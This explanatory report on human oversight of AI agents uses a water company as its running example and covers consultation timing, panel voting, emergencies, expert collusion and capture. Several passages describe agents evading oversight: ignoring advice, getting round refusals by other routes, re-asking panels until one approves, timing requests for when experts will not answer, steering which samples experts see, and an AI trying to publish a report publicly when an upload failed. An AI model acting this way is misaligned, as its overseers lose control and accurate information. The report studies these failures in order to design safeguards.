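The workload grows with the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models how several agents should share one person's limited attention.

In the model, each agent has a task and lacks one piece of information that the task requires. In each period, the agent can search its records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also submit one question per task. The person is available in each period with probability *a* and answers at most one question at a time.

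The agent doesn't know whether the information is in its records at all. Let *p* be the chance that it is, and *α* the chance that a single search finds it if so. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ].

This chance never rises, and normally falls, with each failure. Once the agent has no other work left, its best course depends on two thresholds for the number of failed searches. One determines when it should ask. The other determines when it should stop searching while its question is waiting. With a question waiting and the person unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

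*q*(*k*)(*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of a search, *η* the cost of the person's time to answer and *w* the cost of each period of delay. The person takes 1/*a* periods on average to become available, so the bracket is what a successful search would save.

For example, suppose *p* is 60%, *α* and *a* are both 50%, *w* and *η* are 1, and *c* is 0.1. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after five failures the next has only about a 2% chance, so an agent with a waiting question should stop searching at that point. An agent should ask immediately if the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

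If a search succeeds while a question is waiting, the agent withdraws it. Allowing withdrawal can increase the person's work, because agents then have less reason to hold back from asking. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. How rarely an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it performs.

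Wang and colleagues also prove that no priority score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. In their example, the person should answer an urgent question before a less urgent one, even though the answer to the urgent question is probably in the records. If a third question arrives that only the person can answer, the person should start with the less urgent question. Meanwhile, the agent with the urgent question can search the records, where it will probably find the answer, leaving the person free for the third question. They propose a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18–31% lower than with three standard rules for when to ask.

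The model assumes that the person is always right and never tires. It also deals with missing facts, whereas the experts in a consultation judge the agent's own proposal. The water company's agent should therefore not be able to cancel a consultation by deciding that it has found the answer, though it can cancel by dropping the proposal. If it obtains a new hydrant sample while the experts are working, the result should go into the case file.

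### When nobody answers

If some panel members don't reply, the company can count their silence as approval or as an objection. Suppose each expert misses 20% of consultations but otherwise judges changes as in the earlier comparison of voting rules, with two objections needed to stop a change. The last two columns of the table show the average result per consultation, assuming the $1,600 cost stays the same.

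| | Harmful changes stopped | Good changes refused | Result at 2% risk | Result at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 81% | 5% | $6,200 | $3,500 |
| Silence counts as approval | 65% | 3% | $5,100 | $600 |
| Silence counts as an objection | 85% | 23% | $4,800 | $2,800 |

At a 2% risk the two rules give similar results, but at 5% counting silence as an objection is much better. Finding a replacement expert is better still. At 2%, a full panel is worth over $1,000 more per consultation than either rule, and a reserve expert costs $200.

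If too few experts answer for a valid decision, the company has four options.

| Response | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | The change can wait | A new chlorine dose for the summer |
| Take the safest option | Doing nothing is also dangerous, and time has run out | Opening valves partway after a pump failure |
| Escalate to reserve experts or a manager | The stakes are high, and there is still time | Reversing a large main with hours of water left |
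| Proceed as proposed | The change is cheap and reversible | A small pump adjustment picked for random review |

For each type of decision, people should choose in advance what happens if no expert answers, and code separate from the agent should set the deadline. If the agent can proceed whenever nobody answers, it may learn to ask when experts are unlikely to reply, such as at three in the morning.

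### An emergency in which waiting is dangerous

Suppose a pump fails at 2:00 on a hot night. The reservoir can supply the district for three more hours. After that the pipes will lose pressure, and dirty groundwater may seep in. Water from the second reservoir takes 40 minutes to arrive, so the valves must open by 4:20.

1. **2:00.** Separate software works out the 4:20 deadline, sends the case file to five experts and wakes the duty manager. The agent takes steps that experts have approved in advance, such as lowering the pressure to reduce demand and calling in water tankers.
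2. **3:00.** If at least three experts have answered, their pooled answer determines what happens. Otherwise the software calls reserve experts.
3. **4:00.** If there are still too few answers, the duty manager decides, using whatever answers have arrived.
4. **4:20.** If the manager hasn't decided either, the valve controller allows only the fallback that experts approved in advance: opening the valves partway for an hour while a crew flushes the main.

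If a main bursts and the district has only minutes of pressure left, an hour's consultation may do more harm than good. Suppose that losing pressure and turning the water brown would each cost $400,000. The district has a 30% chance of losing pressure if the agent doesn't reverse the flow, and the reversal has a 5% chance of turning the water brown. Stopping a harmful reversal then saves only $280,000, because the district still risks losing pressure, and refusing a good one costs $120,000. On average, a panel that stops 80% of harmful reversals and refuses 5% of good ones would prevent $11,200 in losses, cause $5,700 in losses and charge $600. The net gain is $4,900, so waiting an hour is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of losing pressure.

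For such emergencies, the experts should judge a plan beforehand and review its use afterwards. EU law takes a similar approach to live facial recognition by police in public places, which normally requires prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, police may start without authorisation in urgent cases but must limit the use to the absolute minimum. They must request authorisation within 24 hours and explain why they couldn't ask earlier. If the authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data.

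The water company could adopt the same rules, although stopping would not clear water that had already turned brown. Pressure sensors should activate the emergency plan, because an agent that can declare an emergency itself can avoid consultation at any time.

### Advice, approval and veto

The agent may only have to hear the experts' advice, it may need the panel's approval under the pooling rule, or a single expert may hold a veto.

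A duty to hear advice is often too weak. The EDPS describes how Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In the water network, advice is enough where a mistake would do little harm, but the system should need approval before it reverses the flow in a large main.

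A veto works best if limited to the holder's own subject. For example, the chemist could veto chlorine doses but not pump schedules. In an emergency, anyone who uses a veto should also have to choose one of the other options, since stopping the reversal may leave the district without water.

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out some of what experts know. An engineer may think that fully opening the valves is too risky but that opening them 30% for an hour is safe. The company should let experts approve a change with conditions and have the valve controller enforce those conditions.

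### Following the procedure but not the advice

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) studied a cheap Google AI model that could get advice from a stronger Google model while it worked. The cheap model kept control of the task, and a separate program learned when it should consult the adviser. On a set of real software bugs, the cheap model alone fixed 18%, the cheap model with well-timed advice fixed 48%, and the stronger model alone fixed 62%.

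In 58% of the remaining failures, the main problem was that the cheap model ignored relevant advice. When the program consulted the adviser about as often but at random moments, this was the main problem in only 16% of failures. Some of this difference is expected, because when advice prevents other errors, ignored advice makes up a larger share of the failures that remain. But the number of such failures was also higher, at roughly 45 in 150 attempts compared with roughly 17 when the consultations were random.

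An AI model classified the failures, and people who checked a sample confirmed that the advice had arrived and the agent had not acted on it. This doesn't prove that following the advice would have fixed the bug. On customer-service tasks, the models ignored less than 7% of the advice, so the problem may depend heavily on the type of work. Still, the failures are good evidence that making an agent ask at the right time doesn't ensure that it uses the answer. If the water company's agent disregarded one refusal in three, the panel would stop about 53% of harmful changes instead of 80%.

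An agent can also ask too late for the answer to matter. When Sowietzki and colleagues let the system's own coordinating model decide when to consult, it asked for advice less than once every two software-bug tasks, and 77% of its requests came in the last third of the work. If a water company's agent has already drained one reservoir before it asks about the flow reversal, its experts have few options left.

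An agent may also obey a refusal and then reach the same result another way. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests. The agent continued with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

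A refusal, like the list of triggers, should therefore cover effects as well as commands. If the panel refuses to reverse the flow, the controller should block every combination of valves and pumps that would reverse it, until a new panel approves the reversal. An approval should cover only the plan the experts saw, and it should expire. The agent needs a new approval if it changes the plan or if the water level falls sharply.

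### Records, reasons and asking again

For every consultation, the company should record the case file, each expert's answers, the pooled result, what the agent did and what happened afterwards. The agent should not be able to edit this record. Without it, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the advice, or whether following it would have been right.

If the agent is allowed to depart from advice, it should first state which point it rejects and what evidence it has. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so a rule that only requires a reason will restrain it very little. The company could let the agent act more cautiously than the panel advised without asking permission, for example by cancelling an approved reversal, but the agent should need a manager's agreement to act less cautiously.

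An agent can also get around a panel by asking repeatedly. Under the earlier assumptions about shared errors, one panel of three stops about 80% of harmful changes. If the agent can take a refused proposal to new panels and needs only one approval, the share stopped falls to 70% with three attempts and 62% with five. It would fall further if the agent chose new panels it expected to approve.

The agent should therefore be allowed to submit each proposal only once, unless there is an important new fact or the agent proposes a smaller step. A second request should go to the same experts where possible and state what has changed. If the company needs a new panel, it should pool the new answers with the old ones. After two refusals, the matter should go to a manager. Claude Code's automatic mode has a similar limit and returns to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row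 or twenty in a session.

### Compulsory consultation in law

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two people to approve a remote biometric identification match before an organisation may act on it. Either person can block action by refusing or by not answering. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, the rule covers, for example, software that searches media archives for a particular person's face or voice. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

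*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rule's start to 2 December 2027, sixteen months after most of the Act took effect (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). There is therefore no evidence yet of how well the rule works.

Much will depend on what "separately" means in practice. The EDPS distinguishes two kinds of double check. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In the other, both judge at the same time without seeing each other's answers, which reduces one person's influence on the other. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both will confirm 4% if their errors are independent and 8.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, the preamble allows both people to come from the same organisation, so they may well share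 training and habits.

Medicine has much more experience with compulsory second opinions. Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004), in *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, randomly assigned 34 hospitals in five Latin American countries either to require a second opinion before any non-emergency caesarean or to continue as before. The trial covered 149,276 births. The researchers had hoped the policy would reduce the caesarean rate by 25%, but it reduced the rate by 7.3%, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 14.5%. They found no sign of harm to mothers or babies, and women in both groups were equally satisfied with their care.

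This is strong evidence that a compulsory second opinion can change decisions, but the effect was small. Far more doctors thought the policy feasible in public hospitals (87%) than in private ones (41%), according to a summary by S. London on the Guttmacher Institute's website.

England requires a second opinion before doctors can give some psychiatric treatments to patients who do not or cannot consent. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the country's care regulator, appoints the psychiatrists who give these opinions. They can approve a treatment plan in whole, in part or not at all. In the year to March 2025, they approved 79% of plans unchanged and made slight changes to most of the others, according to CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25*. The changes suggest the review is more than a formality, but they don't show whether it helped patients.

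After a treatment is approved, hospitals must report on it, and a panel of clinicians checks the reports. About one in five of the 3,758 reports that year needed some follow-up, and a check can lead to an approval being withdrawn.

The service's main weakness is its limited capacity. CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24* describes a shortage of doctors willing or able to do the work. The following year, patients treated in the community waited an average of 94 days for a second opinion. Hospitals and other providers made 15,999 requests and later cancelled 27% of them, including 1,629 because the patient had already left hospital. Some of those patients may have received treatment without consent for their entire stay and never had the second opinion meant to protect them.

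## Collusion among experts

A panel fails if its members secretly agree on what to say, even if it answers on time and its answers bind the agent. The simplest motive is to save effort. An expert at the water company needs about twenty minutes to write an answer and one minute to copy a colleague's. Experts may also want to protect their income. At 15 answers a month, a place on the roster brings in $3,000, and an expert who fears a low score can avoid standing out by matching the others. Two experts might trade favours, each supporting changes that bring work to the other's repair firm. A contractor who profits from a change might also bribe several experts.

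Even people who know the rules are tempted to save effort. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken its rules on using language models. According to Semafor, the organisers had hidden instructions in the papers they sent out for any AI reading them to include certain phrases in its review. These reviewers did not conspire, but people who use the same model can still give matching answers.

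Honest experts also agree, usually because the answer is clear and sometimes because they share training or an outdated pipe map. This looks like collusion in the records, since in both cases two people give the same answers and make the same mistakes. The engineer and the technician in the earlier example, who were so often wrong about the same changes, may have relied on the same bad map or agreed on their answers by phone. Colluders can also deliberately disagree now and then on cases they don't care about.

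### How experts can profit from a shared answer

Paying experts for accuracy can give them a reason to collude. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, make honesty the best policy for an expert who acts alone, but two experts who cooperate can do better than if they both reported honestly. An expert acting alone who believes the chance of harm is 20% and states a probability *f* expects a Brier score of 0.16 + (*f* − 0.2)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* is 20%.

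Suppose the company pays each expert $200 × (1 − Brier score). One expert believes the chance of harm is 20% and the other believes it is 80%.

| | Pay if harm occurs | Pay if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First expert, honest answer of 20% | $72 | $192 |
| Second expert, honest answer of 80% | $192 | $72 |
| Total for two honest answers | $264 | $264 |
| Total if both answer 50% | $300 | $300 |

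If both experts answer 50%, together they earn $36 more than they would by answering honestly, whatever happens. Each receives $150, which is less than the $168 each expected from an honest answer, so they also have to agree on how to divide the money. If the expert whose honest answer would have been closer takes $210 and the other takes $90, each gets $18 more than an honest answer would have paid.

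The same trick works for any number of experts. If *k* experts have beliefs *pᵢ* with an average of *q*, and *o* is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if not, their honest Brier scores add up to

Σ(*pᵢ* − *o*)² = Σ(*pᵢ* − *q*)² + *k*(*q* − *o*)².

The first term on the right measures how much the experts disagree. If they all report *q*, only the second term remains. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) use the same pair of beliefs and prove that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event gives experts who disagree this kind of opportunity. They credit French with suggesting a similar result in 1985.

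The gain from collusion is small when the experts' beliefs are close. The three experts who put the risk of the flow reversal at 0.5%, 2% and 8% would gain 63 cents in total, or about $9 with a logarithmic score multiplied by the same $200. Few people would risk their place on the roster for that, but the harm to the company could be much larger. Under the logarithmic score, the shared answer with the largest guaranteed gain is the average of the experts' log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of 2.0%. The company would approve the change if all three gave that answer, but would refuse it if they answered honestly, because their honest answers average 3.5%.

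Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, point out that a shared answer also hides whether the experts disagreed and makes it impossible to learn which of them is accurate. They found a payment rule that removes the guaranteed gain. With *m* experts, each one receives

*s*(own answer) − (*m* − 1)² · *s*(average of the others' answers) + *α* · (probability that this average gave to what happened),

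where *s* is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, and *α* is a constant that is either negative or very large. The first two terms make a coalition's total pay depend only on the average of its members' answers. The third ensures that changing this average lowers the total under at least one outcome. Colluders could still raise the total they expect, though not the total they are sure of, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents a rule that removes that gain too.

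Few experts would accept such pay. On a panel of five, the others' average would count sixteen times as heavily as the expert's own answer. The rule also doesn't prevent bribes from outside. Paying a flat fee and using scores only to choose experts is more sensible, although experts would still want to protect their scores.

### Paying experts to agree

When no true answer is available, as with refused changes, peer prediction pays experts based on how their answers compare. In the simplest version, two experts earn a dollar whenever they agree.

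*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that fits the water network. Two honest experts both judge a change safe in 40% of cases, both judge it risky in 30%, and differ in the rest. They agree in 70% of cases, so at a dollar per agreement they earn an average of 70 cents per case. If both always answer "safe" without opening the file, they earn the full dollar.

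Dasgupta and Ghosh's repair uses several cases at once. The experts earn a dollar for agreeing on a shared case, but lose a dollar if one expert's answer on a second case matches the other's answer on a third. Two experts who always say "safe" now earn nothing, because they also match on unrelated cases. The honest pair match on unrelated cases 50.5% of the time, so they keep an average of 19.5 cents per case. With only two possible answers, no strategy based on the experts' own judgments pays more than honesty. Shnayder and colleagues' extension, Correlated Agreement, achieves nearly the same for questions with more answers. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) develops a stronger kind of repair, in which honesty pays best whatever strategy the other expert follows.

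These guarantees depend on experts having nothing to coordinate on except their own judgments of the case. Suppose two colluders agree to answer "risky" whenever the case number is odd. They always match on a shared case and match on unrelated ones half the time, so they earn 50 cents per case, over twice what honest experts earn. The repair also pays honest experts little when harm is rare. If two honest experts both see danger in 2% of cases and differ in another 2%, they earn less than 4 cents per case, which gives them little incentive to read the file.

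In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran an online experiment as a repeated game. Participants under peer prediction learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing, while most participants without it were consistently truthful. Shnayder and colleagues cite another experiment in which such coordination was not a problem, perhaps because there were more possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate. Adding AI models to a panel would not solve the problem. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to train and evaluate language models, but its theorems cover one model that deceives alone and do not address collusion.

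Occasional checks against the truth are a better basis for pay. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) compared many peer-prediction schemes with a simpler one that checks some answers against a trusted evaluation and pays a flat amount for the rest. The simpler scheme gave stronger incentives for honesty and needed fewer trusted evaluations. The company can use this scheme by planting cases whose right answers it already knows.

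### How often colluders control a random panel

Suppose six of the 40 experts on the roster collude. The company can draw 658,008 different panels of five. Exactly three colluders sit on 11,220 of these, four on 510 and five on 6. The colluders therefore have a majority on 1.8% of panels, or three to four of the 200 drawn each month.

If approval must be unanimous, the colluders can force a change through only when they hold all five seats, which happens about once in 110,000 panels. But a single colluder can block a change, and at least one sits on 58% of panels. A unanimity rule therefore protects the company well against colluders trying to get a dangerous change approved, but poorly against those trying to stop good changes.

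| Six colluders among 40 experts | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| At least one colluder | 39% | 58% |
| A majority of colluders | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Harmful changes stopped by majority vote if everyone is honest | 80% | 83% |
| Harmful changes stopped if the six always approve | 69% | 74% |

The last two rows use the earlier assumptions about how often honest experts recognise danger. They show that the colluders' influence goes well beyond the panels they control. On a panel of five, two colluders need only one honest colleague to miss the danger. If the six colluders approved everything, panels of five would let through enough extra harm to cost the company about $138,000 a month. If the colluders approved only the changes somebody had paid for, they would do less damage but be harder to catch.

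A fixed panel of five, drawn once at random, has the same 1.8% chance of a colluding majority, but that majority would decide all 200 changes every month. A fixed panel is also easier to corrupt, because a contractor who bribes three of its members controls every decision. If a new panel were drawn at random from a roster of 40 for each change, three bribed experts would form a majority only about once in five months, and the contractor would have to bribe 20 people for a 50% chance of controlling a particular decision.

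Panels are rarely drawn from the whole roster. Suppose every panel of three needs one of five chemists, one of five district technicians and one of 30 engineers. Three chemists and three technicians who collude would then have a majority on 36% of panels. If a rota instead puts three experts on duty at a time, six colluders could sign up for shifts in pairs and hold a majority 22.5% of the time.

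Choosing experts by their scores can make this worse. If the company draws panels of five only from its ten best scorers, and the six colluders got into that group by sharing answers to calibration questions, they would have a majority on 74% of panels. The company should supervise its calibration tests and keep the group it draws from as large as accuracy allows.

### Reviewer rings in computer science

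Computer-science conferences offer the best-documented case of collusion among expert judges. Authors at these conferences often review one another's papers, and reviewers "bid" for the papers they want to review. Littman described how a ring at an AI conference worked in a 2021 article in Communications of the ACM. Its members told each other the titles of their anonymous papers, hid their connections, bid for those papers (sometimes from duplicate accounts) and gave them glowing reviews. Some sent threatening emails to honest reviewers. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* reports that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of these practices.

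Strangers now recruit each other openly. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, collected public posts offering to exchange bids and high scores, and asked why anyone keeps such a bargain. Once a reviewer has a partner's paper, writing the dishonest review takes effort and risks punishment, and the reward depends on what the partner does with a different paper. In a single round, both should therefore cheat each other, and the bargain should never form. It can last if the partners expect to meet again, because authors see their own reviews, deadlines recur every few months and the online group remembers who delivered. In their model, it lasts only if

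*δ* ≥ (expected penalty + effort of writing) / *b* + (cost of the bid) / (*ρb*),

where *δ* is the weight a reviewer gives to the next round, *b* is the value of a favourable review and *ρ* is the chance that a bid leads to the desired paper. Language models reduce the effort. In a simulation, 68% of reviewers could sustain collusion when they wrote reviews by hand and 92% when a machine helped.

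No conference publishes its bids, so Xing and Brian also measured the effects in simulated conferences. An exchange between two people raised the chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded using the most sophisticated strategy, 70 honest papers lost their places. The average quality of accepted papers hardly changed, because the papers that gained or lost places were all near the borderline. A water company that monitored only its overall rate of harm could miss collusion for the same reason.

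Random assignment is the defence with the most support. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) limit the probability that any reviewer is assigned to any given paper. Within that limit, they calculate the probabilities that give the best overall match between reviewers and papers, then use them to draw the assignment by lottery. On data reconstructed from a 2018 conference, a limit of 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible match. The method can also keep close associates, such as people from the same institution, off the same paper with little further loss of match quality.

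In Xing and Brian's simulation, randomisation cut the most effective strategy's success rate from 67% to 31% and kept 96.8% of the match quality. It also makes it harder for colluders to trust each other, because a partner who never bid looks the same as one who bid and lost. Colluders who dropped a partner after a set number of missed assignments had to tolerate three misses without randomisation and seven with it to keep the risk of dropping a loyal partner below about one in ten. But once they tolerated more than five, a partner gained by not bidding at all.

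### Hiding who is on the panel

An outsider can't bribe a panel without knowing who is on it, and colluders can't easily coordinate if they don't know who else has the case. Besides locking the first answers, the company should tell experts only that they have a case and give each a separate channel. It should also keep each expert's vote from the others, so that nobody can prove to a partner or a briber that they voted as agreed. These measures don't stop two experts who are friends from phoning each other, although the twenty-minute limit leaves them little time.

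Hiding experts' names from each other makes it harder for them to judge whose opinion to trust or to notice that a colleague has a stake in the result. If they exchange written reasons under code names, they may still recognise each other by their writing style.

Secrecy can also fail for everyone at once. ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, says it received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment immediately after somebody leaked the names of its authors and reviewers. By its account, the leak covered over 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference, and outsiders offered bribes to several reviewers. The organisers froze the discussion, restored all reviews and scores to their pre-discussion versions, and gave every paper a new area chair, the person who recommends whether to accept it. They were later reassured to find that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much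 as in earlier years, but Xing and Brian's simulation suggests that this is weak evidence against collusion, which barely shows in such totals. After a leak, the water company could likewise return to the first answers it recorded.

### Testing for too much agreement

Some tests look for collusion in the records. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, proceed as follows:

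1. They remove all reviews by a suspected group and calculate how many of the group's own papers would still get in.
2. They do the same for 200 random groups of equal size.
3. They flag the suspected group if its influence exceeds that of almost all the random groups.

Two other versions of the test measure how far the group pushes down other people's papers and how much reviewers disagree about the group's own papers. The researchers added artificial collusion to data from a conference with 2,594 submissions. False alarms stayed below 1%, but the combined tests became reliable only when there were about 20 colluders. The tests also fail if the colluders are a majority.

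Finding a group to suspect is harder, because a roster of 40 contains 3.8 million possible groups of six. Rabinovitz and colleagues narrow the search by grouping reviewers with similar expertise and institutions, but those are also the people most likely to agree honestly. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) found that, in one dataset, colluders could obtain up to 30% of each other's papers without being detected from their bids alone. Testing pairs instead of groups reduces the possibilities to 780, but a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest pairs would still raise about eight false alarms.

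The company can tell collusion from shared training by giving two experts the same case at different times, with the names and places changed. A bad map or a shared textbook will make them agree on the disguised case too, but they can't coordinate their answers if they don't know they have the same case. If they agree on 95% of their ordinary shared cases and only 70% of the disguised ones, the company has good reason to investigate.

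The comparison would need about 35 cases of each kind to detect a difference that large four times out of five. The disguised cases would cost $14,000. A single pair of experts would take nearly four years to share 35 real panels, but the 15 pairs within a suspected group of six would together reach 35 in about three months. The disguised cases must also be about as difficult as real ones, since experts agree more on easy questions.

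Even a clear result doesn't show who copied whom or whether anyone was paid. Before accusing anyone, the company should send the affected decisions to a new panel and examine the suspects' messages and business interests. Meanwhile, it can keep the suspects off the same panels, which causes almost no disruption with a roster of 40 unless they are the only chemists.

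## Capture of experts by the developer, the operator or the AI system

Experts are captured when their judgments drift towards the interests of whoever appoints, pays, informs or persuades them. At the water company, this could be the developer that sells the agent, the managers who run the network, or the agent itself. Experts who never speak to one another can still drift in the same direction if they all depend on the same party. Unlike collusion, capture needs no secret agreement, and the experts may sincerely believe every answer they give.

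### How judgments bend without anyone lying

If managers renew the contracts of experts they find "constructive" and let the other contracts lapse, the panels become more lenient even though no expert has changed their mind. The pattern is easy to miss because each decision not to renew may have a reasonable explanation.

Pay affects the experts who stay. A place on the roster is worth $36,000 a year. If an expert suspects that each refusal lowers the chance of renewal by one percentage point, a refusal has an expected cost of $360, which is more than the $200 fee for the answer. Few people would knowingly endanger a town's water for that amount, but it could lead them to give a borderline proposal the benefit of the doubt. The hope of a later job with the developer can have the same effect.

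Experts also depend on whoever supplies their information. Suppose a water main has ten hydrants, and the agent decides which ones a crew samples. It could send the crew to the seven clean hydrants, skip the three dirty ones, and report the results. A careful engineer would then underestimate the sediment even though every reading was accurate.

Experts can also lose their independence gradually, as they become familiar with the agent. An engineer who has approved a hundred of its proposals without trouble may read the next one less closely, and may start to feel that objecting is like criticising a colleague.

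Finally, the agent can argue for its proposal. An AI's estimate can unintentionally sway people who see it, but an agent can also adapt its arguments to each expert until the expert approves.

### Financial ties on drug committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, asks committees of outside experts to vote on drugs. Many of these experts have ties to drug companies. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties both to the company and to its competitors did not clearly differ from members without ties.

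If 60% of members without ties vote for a drug, these ratios imply that 69% of members with ties only to its maker would do so, as would 88% of those on the maker's advisory board. Companies may invite people who already like their products onto these boards, so we can't tell from the votes how many members changed their minds because of the money. The cause matters less to anyone choosing a panel, because the votes favour the maker either way.

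Other research has found weaker effects. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association, examined 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. Members with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting. Oddly, this difference came from members with ties to competitors. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, although only 11 meetings could be used to test this. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but would not have reversed any result.

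The same article describes a 2005 meeting about three painkillers where financial ties could have mattered more. Experts who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, and the other experts cast 56% of theirs. Without the votes of those who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that committee members with conflicts of interest were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely to under a broader one. Members' level of expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than financial ties did.

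Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and also found mixed evidence about members' votes. The evidence about members of the public who speak at the meetings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties had 3 to 6 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies probably help to bring speakers who already support their drugs, so this difference is also partly due to selection. A committee whose own members have no ties may therefore still hear a slanted selection of patients' experiences.

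Some experts' ties to industry run through other organisations. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers the members who represent patients and consumers. At 38% of 234 meetings, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies, and at 11% the funders included the maker of the drug under review. The study did not examine whether these ties affected votes.

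These studies give fairly good evidence that close, exclusive ties are associated with favourable votes, but little evidence that ordinary ties often change a committee's decision. One biased member can more easily change the decision of a water company's three-member panel than that of an FDA committee, which usually has about a dozen voters.

### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

Stronger evidence about appointment and pay comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly put half of 473 plants under new rules:

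1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen them.

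This goes beyond capture, since many of the auditors must have known that their figures were wrong. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost. The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment contributed. Still, it is strong evidence that the same experts judge differently when the party they judge no longer hires and pays them. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in credit ratings. The ratings of an agency paid by the companies it rated differed more from those of an investor-paid agency when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

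### When an AI system seeks the approval

An AI agent can write to every expert on the roster at any hour and keep a record of what persuaded each of them before, whereas a drug company can send only a few speakers to a meeting. Whether this is dangerous depends on how well language models persuade experts on their own subject.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models persuaded about as well as people. In a more recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models and people argued for British policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition raised participants' agreement by 8.3 points on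 a 100-point scale, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Knowledge of the issue gave people only limited protection. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public discussing politics, so an engineer judging a pipe might be considerably harder to persuade. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, people who rated their own expertise highly were also swayed less, though this finding was exploratory. Scientific American reports that in experiments with election chatbots, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade.

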